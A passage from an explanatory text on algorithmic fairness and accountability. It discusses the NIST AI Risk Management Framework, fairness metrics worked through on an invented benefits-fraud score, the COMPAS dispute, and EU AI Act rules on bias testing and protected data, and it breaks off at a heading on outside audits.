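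NIST never quite defines accountability, but writes that it "presupposes transparency". When life or liberty is at stake, developers and deployers should consider strengthening both, taking into account the resources this would require and any need to protect proprietary information. The passage doesn't identify anyone to whom the organisation must answer. In the list, "accountable" is a quality of the system, which is closer to what Bovens calls accountability as a virtue than to his concept of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum.

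NIST also defines fairness loosely, saying that it "includes concerns for equality and equity" and involves dealing with harmful bias and discrimination. It explains that a stricter definition is difficult because ideas of fairness differ between cultures and between uses. It warns that a system can still be unfair after its developers have reduced harmful bias. The benefits software might flag both ethnic groups equally often, but if claimants can only respond to an investigation through a website that doesn't work with screen readers, blind claimants will still lose money.

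The characteristics can conflict. If group B were very small, the vendor might blur members' records to protect their privacy, and then be unable to tell how accurate the software is for that group. According to NIST, measurement can reveal such a conflict but can't resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. People have to choose the metrics and thresholds, and should be able to justify their choice.

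### Three kinds of bias

The framework's account of bias builds on an earlier NIST document, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270; Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), which divided bias into three kinds by source.

Systemic bias comes from the way institutions work. It requires no prejudice, since a group can be disadvantaged because most people follow the existing rules. If the city's inspectors have always concentrated on one neighbourhood, the city's case files contain this bias before any software is built.

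Statistical and computational bias is systematic error in data or algorithms, often caused by a sample that does not represent the population. A vendor may introduce this bias by training its software on one city's claims and selling it to another city.

The framework uses the term "human-cognitive bias" for systematic errors in people's thinking. A caseworker who knows the software has flagged a claim may see fraud in a missing receipt that would otherwise look like an oversight. The three kinds of bias can reinforce one another. For example, the caseworker's finding may later become training data.

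Schwartz and colleagues complained that organisations concentrate on statistical bias and overlook the other two. Rebalancing the training data doesn't change where inspectors go. They were also sceptical of human oversight as a remedy, because people are mostly unaware of their own biases, and learning about them doesn't bring them under control. That is a problem for any rule that relies on a caseworker to correct the software.

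US law offered no single way to measure bias either. The best-known test is the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines on hiring. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. But federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a plaintiff must show that a gap is large enough to matter in practice, or only that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing groups can also miss disability discrimination, since a test may screen out one person because of a disability even when disabled applicants as a group do as well as everyone else.

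### Govern and Map

The core of the framework is four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result. Under Measure 2.11, for example, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". Most of the others are also written in the passive, so they rarely specify who should do the work. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory and, like the framework itself, is voluntary.

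Govern concerns the organisation as a whole. Under Govern 2, staff know and document who is responsible for what, and executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks. In the city, a director would have to take responsibility for the decision to use the score, which would make it harder for the vendor, the IT department and the caseworkers to blame one another. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team informs these decisions. Govern 5 covers feedback from outside the team, which the developers regularly incorporate once it has been "adjudicated", though NIST does not specify who adjudicates it.

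Govern 6 covers suppliers. NIST warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and may tolerate more risk than its customer. A careful city would therefore ask for the vendor's test results before signing the contract, while it still has bargaining power.

The Playbook goes further than the framework towards outside accountability. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook's chapter on the Govern function, suggests protection for whistleblowers, ways for affected people to contest outcomes, and policies on publishing impact assessments, audits and test results, though these policies need not require publication. It also recommends letting people opt out, which makes sense for a chatbot but hardly for a fraud check, since dishonest claimants would be the most likely to opt out.

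According to the same chapter, some techniques for reducing bias use demographic data and could conflict with the ban on disparate treatment. If the vendor set a different flagging threshold for each ethnic group to even out the results, it might solve the legal problem of unequal results but violate that ban.

In the Map function, the organisation prepares for measurement by describing the system's purpose and assumptions, the laws that apply and the people it may affect. Several subcategories would be useful in the invented city. Map 2.3 includes construct validation, which means checking that a variable measures what its users think it measures. Like Article 10 of the AI Act, this would make the vendor face the weakness of its "irregular claim" labels. Map 3.2 covers the costs of errors, including non-financial costs such as the days an innocent claimant spends looking for old bank statements.

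Under Map 5.1, the organisation estimates how likely and how serious each impact is. It can draw on earlier uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. An advocacy group's audit of another city's benefits software would be this kind of evidence. After completing the Map function, the organisation should know enough to decide whether it wants the system.

### Measuring fairness

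Measure 2.11 is a single sentence, and most of the practical advice on it is in the Playbook. NIST's *Measure* describes a fairness assessment that the city and its vendor could carry out as follows:

1. They identify the types of harm. The score may deny people money, and it may also work less well for some groups than for others.
2. They identify the groups at risk, including overlapping ones such as older women in group A.
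3. They quantify the harm, with a general fairness metric if one is appropriate and with others that they develop together with affected communities.
4. They look for differences between and within groups that matter in this setting, and ask experts to find the causes.

The general metrics include demographic parity, which compares how often the software flags each group, and equalized odds, which compares its error rates across groups. Software can satisfy one metric but not the other, so the organisation has to choose which to apply. The Playbook also recommends checking the inputs for proxies, such as ZIP codes and credit scores.

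The organisation then defines "acceptable levels of difference" and decides what it will do if the system exceeds them. The Playbook mentions law, ethics and business requirements as things to consider, but gives no figure. Suppose the city allows a gap of five percentage points in the false positive rate, the share of claimants who have done nothing wrong but whom the software still flags. Of the 1,000 claimants in group A, 800 have done nothing wrong, so the software could flag 40 more of them than it would at group B's rate and stay within the city's limit.

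A US city that has no record of its claimants' ethnic origin can't calculate this gap. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure, and according to the Playbook it should also give its reasons. This is one of the better ideas in the framework, because a file with separate entries for "we found no discrimination" and "we did not look" makes the two much harder to confuse than they are in a press release.

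### Assessors, communities and appeals

Measure 1.3 allows either independent assessors or the organisation's own experts to assess a system, as long as those experts were not its front-line developers. An expert from another department is therefore enough. NIST does suggest in the Playbook that organisations check whether their assessors have the independence, standing and resources to do the job properly.

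The same subcategory covers consultation with affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". This condition is strange because claimants bear most of the risk of a wrong flag, yet a city that tolerates more of that risk has less reason to consult them.

Measure 3.3 covers processes through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. The organisation also uses the appeals as data about the system. NIST recommends counting and classifying them, finding out how many people know they can appeal, and keeping statistics on complaints, response times and how often staff override the software. If caseworkers dropped half of the flags in group A and a tenth in group B, the city would have good reason to suspect the software, though it would need some information about ethnic origin to notice the difference.

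Appeals are an uneven source of evidence because people who fear the authorities or don't read the language well may never file one, and they may disproportionately belong to the group the software treats worse. The framework also does not specify who hears an appeal or whether that person can restore a payment.

### Manage

Under Manage, the organisation decides what to do about the risks it has found, starting with whether to go ahead with the system. Manage 1.3 lists four responses: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk. The city could mitigate the risk of wrong flags by continuing payments during an investigation, or avoid it by not using the score. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, mentions insurance, warranties and contracts as ways to transfer risk. These may compensate the city for the cost of a lawsuit, but they won't pay a claimant's rent in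 the meantime.

An organisation may also accept a risk, provided that it documents the decision. Manage 1.4 covers documenting the remaining risks to the system's buyers and end users. NIST uses "end users" to mean the people who operate a system, who here are the caseworkers. Claimants count as "affected individuals", whom Manage 1.4 does not mention. They are included in Manage 4.3, under which the organisation tells affected communities about incidents and errors.

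Under Manage 2.1, organisations should compare an AI system with alternatives that don't use AI. For example, the city could inspect claims at random. It would probably find fewer irregularities per inspection, but it would learn how common they are in each neighbourhood, which it can't learn from its old files.

The framework comes closest to a prohibition in its introduction. Where a system's risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, NIST writes that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks. The organisation itself decides whether they are unacceptable.

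### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the NIST framework to a particular use or technology. The best-known profile covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them is "harmful bias or homogenization". Homogenization means that outputs are too much alike. NIST also warns of a related problem, in which many organisations rely on the same model. If every large employer in a region screens applicants with one model, a person it wrongly rejects may be unable to find work with any of them.

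For Measure 2.11, the profile adds tests for systems that generate text. Evaluators can run standard sets of questions that reveal stereotypes, or change one detail in a prompt, such as a person's gender, and see whether the answer changes. They should also look for less obvious proxies, including dialect. The profile recommends applying ordinary fairness metrics to any business process that relies on generative AI and produces a category or a number. If the city used a language model to summarise each claim for caseworkers, it would need to compare the resulting decisions for groups A and B, because checking the summaries for offensive language would miss most of the harm.

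A footnote in the profile raises a difficulty that applies to the whole framework. Harm is judged against a baseline, and people disagree about which baseline is right when the harm is a gap between groups. NIST avoids this disagreement by choosing examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system. This sets a high bar for showing harm. If the city's inspectors used to be even more biased than the software, both groups might be better off than before, but the software could still wrongly flag group A more often, and that gap could still be unlawful under anti-discrimination law.

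In April 2026, NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announced a further profile, this one for critical infrastructure such as power and water. So far NIST has published only a concept note for it.

### The records for the benefits score

A city and vendor that took the framework seriously would end up with a substantial file. Its main contents would be as follows.

| Record | Subcategories | What it would contain for the benefits score |
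|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Govern 1.6 | The software's version, its documentation and the people to contact |
| Responsibilities | Govern 2.1, 2.3 | Who tests, who monitors, and which executive answers for the decision |
| Context and purpose | Govern 1.1, Map 1.1 | What the score is for, which laws apply, and the assumptions behind it |
| Risk tolerance | Map 1.5 | How many wrong flags, and how large a gap between groups, the city will accept |
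| Impact assessment | Map 3.2, 5.1 | How likely and how serious wrongly stopped payments are |
| Data and tests | Map 2.3, Measure 2.1 | Where the labels came from, and how the vendor tested the software |
| Fairness evaluation | Measure 2.11 | Results for groups A and B, or for whatever groups the city can identify |
| Unmeasured risks | Measure 1.1 | What the city did not check, and why |
| Appeals and overrides | Measure 2.8, 3.3 | How often claimants appeal and win, and how often caseworkers drop a flag |
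| Decision and remaining risks | Manage 1.1, 1.4 | Why the city went ahead, and which risks it accepted |
| Incidents | Manage 4.3 | Errors found in use, and whom the city told about them |

This file would resemble the AI Act's technical documentation combined with the city's impact assessment, and would be very useful to a court or a journalist. The previous table, for the AI Act, could include a column for who may read each record, but the framework provides no basis for one. In the Playbook, NIST recommends a secure repository open to "relevant AI Actors and appropriate personnel", and claimants are unlikely to count as appropriate personnel. Public-records laws might open some of a city's files, but would not normally cover those that a private employer keeps about its hiring software.

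### What the framework leaves out

The framework does not require any particular fairness metric, and NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry rule sets a limit on risk, organisations should define a reasonable one themselves. The framework also has no procedure for certifying compliance. A company can truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF whether it has adopted three of the 72 subcategories or all of them.

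The framework does not require organisations to publish anything, and no regulator supervises it. NIST develops it and answers questions about it, but the text does not provide for inspections, complaints to the agency or penalties.

When NIST published the framework in 2023, it was also unclear whether the framework worked. NIST described evaluations of the framework's effectiveness as future work and encouraged users to check for themselves whether it had improved their management of risk. Users would presumably look at their own policies and test results, which are the framework's focus, and might reach a different conclusion from the people their software had wrongly flagged.

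### Flexibility and self-judgement

NIST chose this design because it wanted one document that could serve a hospital, a bank and a city benefits office, under whatever laws apply to each, and a fixed metric would not have suited them all. The design also lets a small organisation begin with the parts it can afford. Because the framework is voluntary, an organisation may record its doubts more candidly than it would in a file for an inspector, although the possibility that a court could order it to hand over the record may make it more cautious.

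The framework's most underrated benefit may be its shared vocabulary. When the city asks the vendor for its Measure 2.11 results, both sides know roughly what that means. Outsiders can use the vocabulary too. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil-liberties group, distils the framework into its main instructions and interprets Measure as a call for regular tests of fairness and accountability, among other things. An advocacy group can then ask a company why it doesn't do what a federal agency recommends, which is harder to dismiss than a demand of the group's own.

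One objection to the framework is that an organisation using it answers only to itself. It chooses the metric, sets the limit, picks the assessor and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, someone else must be able to question the actor and pass judgement. An executive who questions the developers meets that definition inside the organisation, but usually wants the product to succeed, and the claimants take no part in the questioning.

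NIST largely concedes the point. It writes that organisations need suitable accountability mechanisms and incentives for risk management to work, and that "Use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes". This makes the framework easier to defend as a method for organisations that already have a reason to care. That reason has to come from outside the framework, such as from a contract, a lawsuit, bad publicity or one of the state laws that reward companies for using it. Without such a reason, the organisations most likely to follow Measure 2.11 are probably those that would have tested for bias anyway.

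### The revision

The framework's treatment of discrimination may soon change. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, as well as references to misinformation and climate change, according to NIST's *Executive Summary*. NIST had already planned a formal review by 2028, but this instruction decided part of the outcome in advance.

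How much the framework will change depends on how broadly NIST interprets the call to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The phrase appears in few places, mainly in Govern 3, a category about giving priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and also in an appendix that lists the kinds of experts who help design AI systems. NIST could delete both references and leave every test for bias intact, since Measure 2.11 mentions only fairness and bias. A broader edit could also remove "equity" from the definition of fairness, and demographic diversity from the subcategories on who makes decisions. Federal departments have been abandoning their disparate-impact rules, so the broader edit is at least conceivable.

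In August 2026 NIST said it was still working on the revised version and would update the Playbook afterwards. It is unclear whether it had released either by December 2026. In September the government told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". NIST's retitled topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

Organisations can keep using version 1.0 even after a new version appears. But if a city's contract requires a vendor to follow "the NIST AI RMF" without naming a version, that requirement could come to mean something different from what the city intended when it signed.

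## What fairness measures can and cannot show

Article 10 of the AI Act requires vendors to look for bias, and NIST's Measure 2.11 recommends it, but neither specifies what to calculate, and the same results can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. We know the status of every claim in the invented city, so bad data cannot be the reason when two measures conflict there.

### Measuring the benefits score

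Suppose the software catches 60% of the irregular claims in each group, and half of the claims it flags in each group are irregular. Group A has 200 irregular claims, so the software catches 120 and wrongly flags another 120. Group B has 100, so the software catches 60 and wrongly flags another 60.

The flag rate is the share of a group that the software flags. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whose claims are irregular. The false positive rate is the share of people with no irregular claim whom the software flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with an irregular claim whom it misses.

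| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Irregular claims | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 60 |
| Flag rate | 24% | 12% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 120 of 800, or 15% | 60 of 900, or 6.7% |

The vendor could truthfully report that its software is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of irregular claims in both. A claimants' association could also truthfully report that an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an innocent person in group B. A caseworker with a flagged file cares about precision, which is the probability that something is wrong with it, while claimants who have done nothing wrong care about the false positive rate, which is their probability of being investigated anyway.

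The flag rate is the easiest of these measures to obtain because an auditor can calculate it without knowing whose claims are irregular. But it doesn't show whether a system is accurate. Perfect software would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and so would fail any test that required equal flag rates.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule in the US hiring guidelines compares the share of each group that gets the good outcome, such as passing a test. It has no legal role in benefits cases, but an auditor might still use it. For a claimant, the good outcome is to avoid being flagged, as 76% of group A and 88% of group B do. Dividing 76 by 88 gives 0.86, which is above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, so the score passes.

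Yet the software flags group A twice as often as group B. If the auditor compared the flagged shares instead, the ratio would be 12/24, or 0.5, far below the threshold of 0.8. When the bad outcome is fairly rare, most people in every group avoid it, so the ratio between the shares who avoid it stays close to 1. The city could flag 20% of group A and nobody in group B, and the ratio of unflagged shares would be exactly 0.80, which isn't below the threshold. The rule is much more sensitive when few people get the good outcome, as with a job that attracts hundreds of applicants.

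The official status of the rule is in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) criticised in its June opinion on disparate impact. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC expected to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but it is unclear whether the EEOC has issued a final rule.

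Employers still have reasons to do the calculation. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact will outlast the Guidelines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes the analysis as a statistical method rather than a legal theory, and adds that data can also help prove intentional discrimination.

### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the gap between the two false positive rates follows from the base rates by simple algebra. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, FNR is the false negative rate, PPV is the precision and FPR is the false positive rate.

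1. The group contains N × p irregular claims, and the software catches N × p × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is this number divided by the N × (1 − p) people with nothing wrong. N cancels out.

The result is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

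For group A this gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%. For group B it gives 0.111 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%. Only the base-rate term differs. As long as the software wrongly flags some claims and catches some irregular ones, groups with different base rates but equal precision and equal false negative rates must have unequal false positive rates. Retraining cannot change this, because the equation doesn't depend on how the software works and would also apply to human inspectors.

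The city therefore has to choose which equality to give up. It could reduce group A's false positive rate to 6.7% and keep 50% precision, but the software would then catch only 27% of the irregular claims in group A, compared with 60% in group B. Or it could equalise both kinds of error and let precision differ. If the software caught 60% of irregular claims and wrongly flagged 10% of innocent claimants in both groups, 60% of flags would be correct in group A but only 40% in group B.

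Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ between groups may be the best option in at least some cases. One way is to set a different flagging threshold for each ethnic group, though this risks unlawful disparate treatment.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about risk scores, without any flagging threshold. They considered three conditions:

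- the scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to have an irregular claim, whichever group they belong to;
- people with nothing wrong have the same average score in both groups;
- people with an irregular claim have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the software predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

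Each of the three is hard to dismiss as a technicality. Without calibration, an official has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently depending on their group. If the averages differ, innocent people in one group get higher scores, on average, than innocent people in the other.

A gap can be reduced even where these theorems apply. If the vendor raised precision to 80% and still caught 60% of irregular claims, the false positive rates would fall to 3.8% in group A and 1.7% in group B. Group A's rate would still be 2.25 times group B's, but the difference would shrink from 8.3 percentage points to 2.1, and far fewer innocent people would face an investigation.

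### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between fairness measures is about COMPAS, software from the US company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request and matched them to court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treats both "medium" and "high" scores as higher risk.

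| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk, and among those who did, white defendants were more likely to be labelled low risk.

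Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected this conclusion "unequivocally". Northpointe's preferred test was precision, the share of defendants labelled higher-risk who reoffended. In ProPublica's own data, precision was similar for the two groups, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well within each race. Given two defendants of the same race, one who reoffended and one who didn't, it gave the one who reoffended the higher score about 62% of the time for both races in ProPublica's analysis. In an earlier Northpointe study, the figures were 67% for black defendants and 69% for white defendants.

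Chouldechova's equation reconciles the two sets of figures. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, a label that is roughly equally precise for both groups must have unequal error rates. To give black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants at equal precision, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70% of black reoffenders.

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of neglecting base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* gives two answers. One is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely reoffenders are to get the label than other people. It was 1.6 for black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants, and ProPublica presented this comparison as independent of base rates. But if precision is equal and base rates differ, the likelihood ratios must also differ. In the invented city, the software is equally precise for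 both groups, but the ratio is 4 for group A and 9 for group B.

ProPublica's stronger answer is that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after it adjusted for criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending. Chouldechova looked only at people who did not reoffend and found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants before similar adjustments and 1.7 times as high after them. The factors in the data do not explain the remaining gap, though some unrecorded difference could.

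ProPublica's data was also flawed, because the files contained too many reoffenders. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This error inflated the base rates and precision, but it did not affect the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

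The right measure depends largely on what happens to people who get the label. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk label brings a heavier penalty, a gap in false positive rates means that people who did not reoffend are punished more heavily, on average, in one group than in the other. The same calculation applies to benefits. If every flag stopped payments for 30 days, innocent claimants would lose an average of 4.5 days of payments in group A and 2 days in group B. If a flag instead brought an offer of help with the paperwork, a false positive would do the claimant very little harm, and missing people who needed help would be the more serious error.

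### What past investigations leave out

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on arrest records, but many people who commit crimes are never arrested. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Anyone who reoffended without being arrested is counted as not having reoffended. If the police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in the other, every measure in the table could be misleading.

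Case files on benefits have the same weakness. Suppose that in another city 15% of claims are irregular in both groups, but inspectors have found 80% of the irregular claims in group A and only 40% of those in group B. The recorded base rates will be 12% and 6%. The vendor could then defend flagging group A twice as often as a response to a real difference, and cite the impossibility theorems in support. But the true base rates are equal, so the theorems don't rule out equal treatment.

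Random inspections would reveal this, unlike the files or more follow-up of the software's flags. A test on old files may also fail to predict what happens in live use, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair model for welfare checks.

### Small groups

Random inspections are expensive, so samples are likely to be small. Suppose the invented city inspects 100 random claims from each group and finds the same proportions as in the full data. The software has wrongly flagged 12 of the 80 innocent claimants in group A's sample and 6 of the 90 in group B's. The gap is still 8.3 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 18. The sample is therefore compatible with no difference between the groups or with one twice as large as the real gap. With all 2,000 claimants, the interval would run from about 5 to 11.

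The uncertainty grows as the groups get smaller. If group A's sample includes 20 innocent older women and the software has flagged three of them, their false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. NIST rightly recommends looking at overlapping groups like this one, but most cities would have too few cases to learn much.

A vendor with small samples could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" for one group after another. Those results would be almost useless without confidence intervals, which show how large a difference the test could have missed.

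### Why EU law has no fixed threshold

Even perfect data would not settle whether a disparity is unlawful in the EU. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU discrimination law is designed not to rely on a fixed metric. Software can calculate a disparity, but it can't make the decisions that judges make case by case: which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, how large a disparity must be and which evidence is relevant. The paper calls this approach "contextual equality".

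A formula applied to a single test result cannot show whether a disparity has persisted, which may matter in law. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court thought that these figures did not appear to show a "considerably smaller percentage" of women, but added that a smaller disparity might be enough to suggest discrimination if it persisted for a long time.

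Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell still want courts to have statistics, and they propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard piece of evidence. It compares a group's share of the people with the bad outcome to its share of everyone else. In the invented city, group A makes up 67% of flagged claimants and 46% of the rest. The auditor then repeats the comparison among similar people, such as claimants with the same household size, to see whether a legitimate factor explains the disparity. A judge would still decide which factors are legitimate and whether the city can justify any remaining disparity.

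Hilde Weerts and colleagues broadly agree, writing in the subtitle of *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) that the law "is not a decision tree". But they think metrics can be useful if developers state the moral assumptions behind them and compare those assumptions with the courts' reasoning.

The more serious objection to a purely contextual approach is how much freedom it gives organisations. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which developers choose the metric that makes their system look fair. The vendor of the benefits score could advertise that it has equal precision and equal false negative rates and passes the four-fifths rule, but omit the false positive rates. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) argues that without clearer guidance AI systems may perpetuate existing biases, and sketches a framework of quantified fairness criteria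 to provide that guidance.

A compulsory metric would stop this selective reporting, but it would favour one side of a trade-off that the law leaves open. Compulsory public reporting, which Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt support, would avoid that problem. The reports would need only four numbers for each group: correct flags, wrong flags, missed irregular claims and innocent people not flagged. Anyone could use these to calculate every measure in the benefits table.

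### Choosing a measure under the AI Act

The Act makes the choice harder because Article 10 concerns the data that go into a system, whereas most fairness metrics measure its outputs. Meding notes that researchers have done relatively little work on measuring bias in input data. The Act regulates biased outputs directly only when a system keeps learning in use, and a technical standard may not be able to go further than the Act. On a strict reading, a vendor might satisfy Article 10 without calculating a false positive rate, although its technical documentation would still need some metric for "potentially discriminatory impacts".

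The Act's accuracy requirement is similarly open-ended. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds that neither the Act nor existing technical standards specify which performance metric to use in a given context, or what form a justification should take. Choosing a metric means deciding which errors matter most, so an engineer who treats the choice as purely technical may be making a policy decision without noticing.

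Other recent work concerns how to justify the choice of metric. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) proposes using fairness metrics as criteria for judging discrimination risks during conformity assessment. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that an impact assessment has to explain why it relies on one metric rather than another. In its example of a loan system, one might start from the metric that most affects people's financial situation. In the invented city, this approach would favour the false positive rate if a flag stops payments. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't settle how to weigh an innocent claimant's lost rent against the public money that a missed claim costs.

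The choice of fairness metric can also depend on whom the organisation asks. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people chose among eight fairness metrics, or built their own, for a credit-rating scenario. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision would be the same if the person belonged to another group. AI experts more often use demographic parity, which is easier to implement. Only six participants used the same metric for every characteristic they considered, as experts often do. If the city let its vendor's engineers choose, they would probably pick a different metric from the one its claimants would pick.

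### Data on protected traits

These comparisons require knowing which group each person belongs to. ProPublica could compare defendants by race because the Broward County sheriff recorded it and Florida has strong open-records laws. European benefits offices often have no record of people's race.

EU data-protection law puts ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation among its "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not on the list, so an organisation can usually check whether its software treats women worse than men, but may be unable to run the same check for ethnic minorities. Partial substitutes include asking volunteers their ethnic origin, guessing it from names or addresses, or searching for unusual clusters, as in the audit of the Dutch student-finance agency. But volunteers may not be typical,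 and guesses put some people in the wrong group, which can hide a real gap.

The United States has long collected more of this information but is now cutting back. For six decades the EEOC used employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers to look for signs of discrimination. In July 2026 it proposed to abolish the reports (EEOC, 2026), and it has since voted two to one to end them, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The reports covered people who already had jobs, so they could not have shown how software treated rejected applicants, but they could have helped the regulator decide which employers to examine more closely.

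### What Article 4a permits

The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* allows organisations to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet all of the following conditions, in addition to ordinary data-protection law:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures protect them;
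- only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access;
- no other party receives the data or gets access to them;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

Before the 2026 amendments, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The permission now also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that a deployer's actions can cause bias, and so can systems outside the high-risk rules. They mention tools that score applications for public permits and licences. The permission already applies, ahead of the high-risk rules of December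 2027, so vendors can start testing now.

The article states that it "does not create any obligation" for those it newly covers to look for bias. The city has a reason not to look, because finding a serious gap could force it to stop using the score. The vendor still has its duty under Article 10.

The vendor may struggle to carry out its duty to test, because the claimants deal with the city. If the city asked them about their ethnic origin and relied on Article 4a to use the answers, the ban on access by other parties would seem to prevent it from passing those answers to the vendor. The two might find another legal basis, or the city might run the vendor's tests itself and send back only the totals. But the Act does not require the city to do so, so the vendor depends on the city's goodwill to meet its duty.

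The deletion rule protects claimants from later misuse of their data but makes a test harder to repeat. Once the city deletes the data, a court or regulator that doubts the result can check the totals but not how the city assigned people to groups. The ban on access by others also applies to journalists and civil-society auditors, so a city that wanted an independent check could not rely on Article 4a to share the data with them.

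## Tests of systems from the outside

The claimants' association in the invented city cannot see the vendor's bias tests or any data on claimants' ethnic origin. Such outsiders can still test a system if they can use it themselves.

The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who did much to establish such tests, hold that a company is accountable to everyone its products affect, including people who are neither shareholders nor customers. Since few companies have a legal duty to answer all these people, Raji and Buolamwini rely on public pressure. They call a test designed to make companies act an "actionable audit".

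In Bovens's terms, the public is the forum and bad publicity is the first consequence. The auditors supply the evidence, so the company cannot stop the process by keeping quiet. It can still ignore the questions, and some companies have little reason to worry about bad publicity, which probably does more harm to a firm that sells to millions of consumers than to one that sells scoring software to a dozen city governments.

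### How an outside test works

Most of the skill in an outside test goes into preparing the inputs. To test hiring software, auditors can submit the same résumé under two names, one more common among Black Americans and one more common among white Americans. Because the qualifications are identical, they can't explain a different answer, and the auditors don't need to know who would have been good at the job. Base rates, which were central to the COMPAS dispute, therefore don't matter here.

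A matched-pair test only shows whether the software reacts to what the auditors changed. If the software marks people down for their postal code and both résumés have the same address, the test will miss this.

Auditors can instead collect real cases with known answers, include enough people from each group, and compare error rates across the groups. This can reveal that a system works worse for some groups even when nobody knows which feature is responsible. The method requires reliable answers, which are easy to get for some tasks but very hard for others, such as deciding which benefit claims are irregular.

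### Gender Shades

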